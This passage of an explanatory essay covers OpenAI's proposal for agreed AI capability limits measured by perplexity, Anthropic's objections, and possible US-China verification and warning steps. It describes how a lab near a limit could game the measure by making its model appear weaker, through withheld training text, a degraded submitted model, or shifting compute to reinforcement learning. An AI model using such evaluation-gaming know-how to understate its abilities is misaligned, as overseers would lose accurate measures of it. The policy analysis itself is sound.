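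On November 30, 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Amodei's waiting period, by contrast, makes every lab wait a fixed time, however good its safeguards are. Under OpenAI's plan, a lab with good safeguards might hardly have to slow down, while one without them might have to stop for years.

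Such limits need a common measure of ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The tester gives the model a passage one word at a time (in practice, often a part of a word) and records the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next. For *n* words with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ,

perplexity = (1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ))^(1/*n*).

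If a model gives three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is the cube root of 64, or 4. Its average uncertainty is the same as in a choice among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity.

The measure would suit an agreement because it is a single number and takes little compute to calculate. It also improves fairly predictably as a model gets more compute, so a lab can estimate before a big run whether the result will cross a limit. Anyone can measure it on a Chinese open-weight model after release without asking the Chinese government.

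Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, was lead author on the 2020 paper that made this regularity famous. On December 4 he replied to OpenAI in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, arguing that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that labs could easily game it, and that using it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

Kaplan's first objection is hard to dispute. A model can learn to use tools, break into computers or work on a task for days without becoming better at predicting ordinary text. Perplexity is also a poor way to compare AI with people. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even fairly small language models were better than humans at predicting the next word, so perplexity can't show how much better a model is than people at science or hacking.

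Gaming the test is a bigger problem here than with an ordinary benchmark, because a lab near a limit would want its model to look weaker. It could leave the kinds of text that the test uses out of the training data, or submit a version of the model that predicts such text badly. A secret test set would make this harder, and outside evaluators could check that the lab had submitted the model it really uses.

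The third objection follows from the first. A lab that had reached the limit could stop improving its model's predictions and spend the compute on reinforcement learning instead. It would comply with the rule while making the model better at acting on its own, the ability that caused the incidents of 2026. Counting all the compute that goes into a model would close this loophole but would miss gains from better algorithms. A workable limit would probably need several measures and apply as soon as a model reached the threshold for any of them, but it would then lose the simplicity that made perplexity attractive.

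Kaplan was open to a common measure and offered to work with OpenAI on the problem. Within four days of the proposal, and for the purpose of slowing down, he had published a measure of the ability of a direct competitor's models, Anthropic's own perplexity figures. The labs have not agreed on any limit, and OpenAI has not said publicly which of its plans a limit would delay.

### What would count as progress

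Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Publishing a list of the incidents that require a warning, naming the offices that will receive warnings at any hour, and testing the channel regularly would be more useful than another statement that humans should control AI, which would add little. The first real alert would be better evidence of good faith than any of these steps, especially if a government used it to report an embarrassing failure that the other had not discovered. That government would be giving up some secrecy and prestige.

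Cooperation on testing could start small too. Bessent expects an exchange of good practices, which might involve only presentations at a meeting. If American and Chinese testers agreed on what counts as a dangerous result and then applied that standard to a model from each country, they would have the beginnings of a shared threshold.

The two governments could also test verification methods before they agree to any limits. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. In the 1970s their governments had signed two treaties limiting such tests but had not ratified them, partly because the United States doubted that it could measure Soviet explosions accurately. Both treaties took effect in 1990. For AI, each country could open one data centre, declare what it was running, and let the other's engineers try to detect a false declaration. Even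 a failed trial would show which equipment to fix before anyone relied on it.

The clearest progress among the labs would be legal permission to coordinate, followed by a numerical limit. The test would come when a lab reached that limit with a competitor close behind. If the lab delayed a finished model because it couldn't yet show that its safeguards were good enough, and the competitor observed the same limit, they would have shown that rivals can slow down together. Washington could then propose to Beijing a rule that American companies already follow, and ask Chinese labs to accept the same checks.
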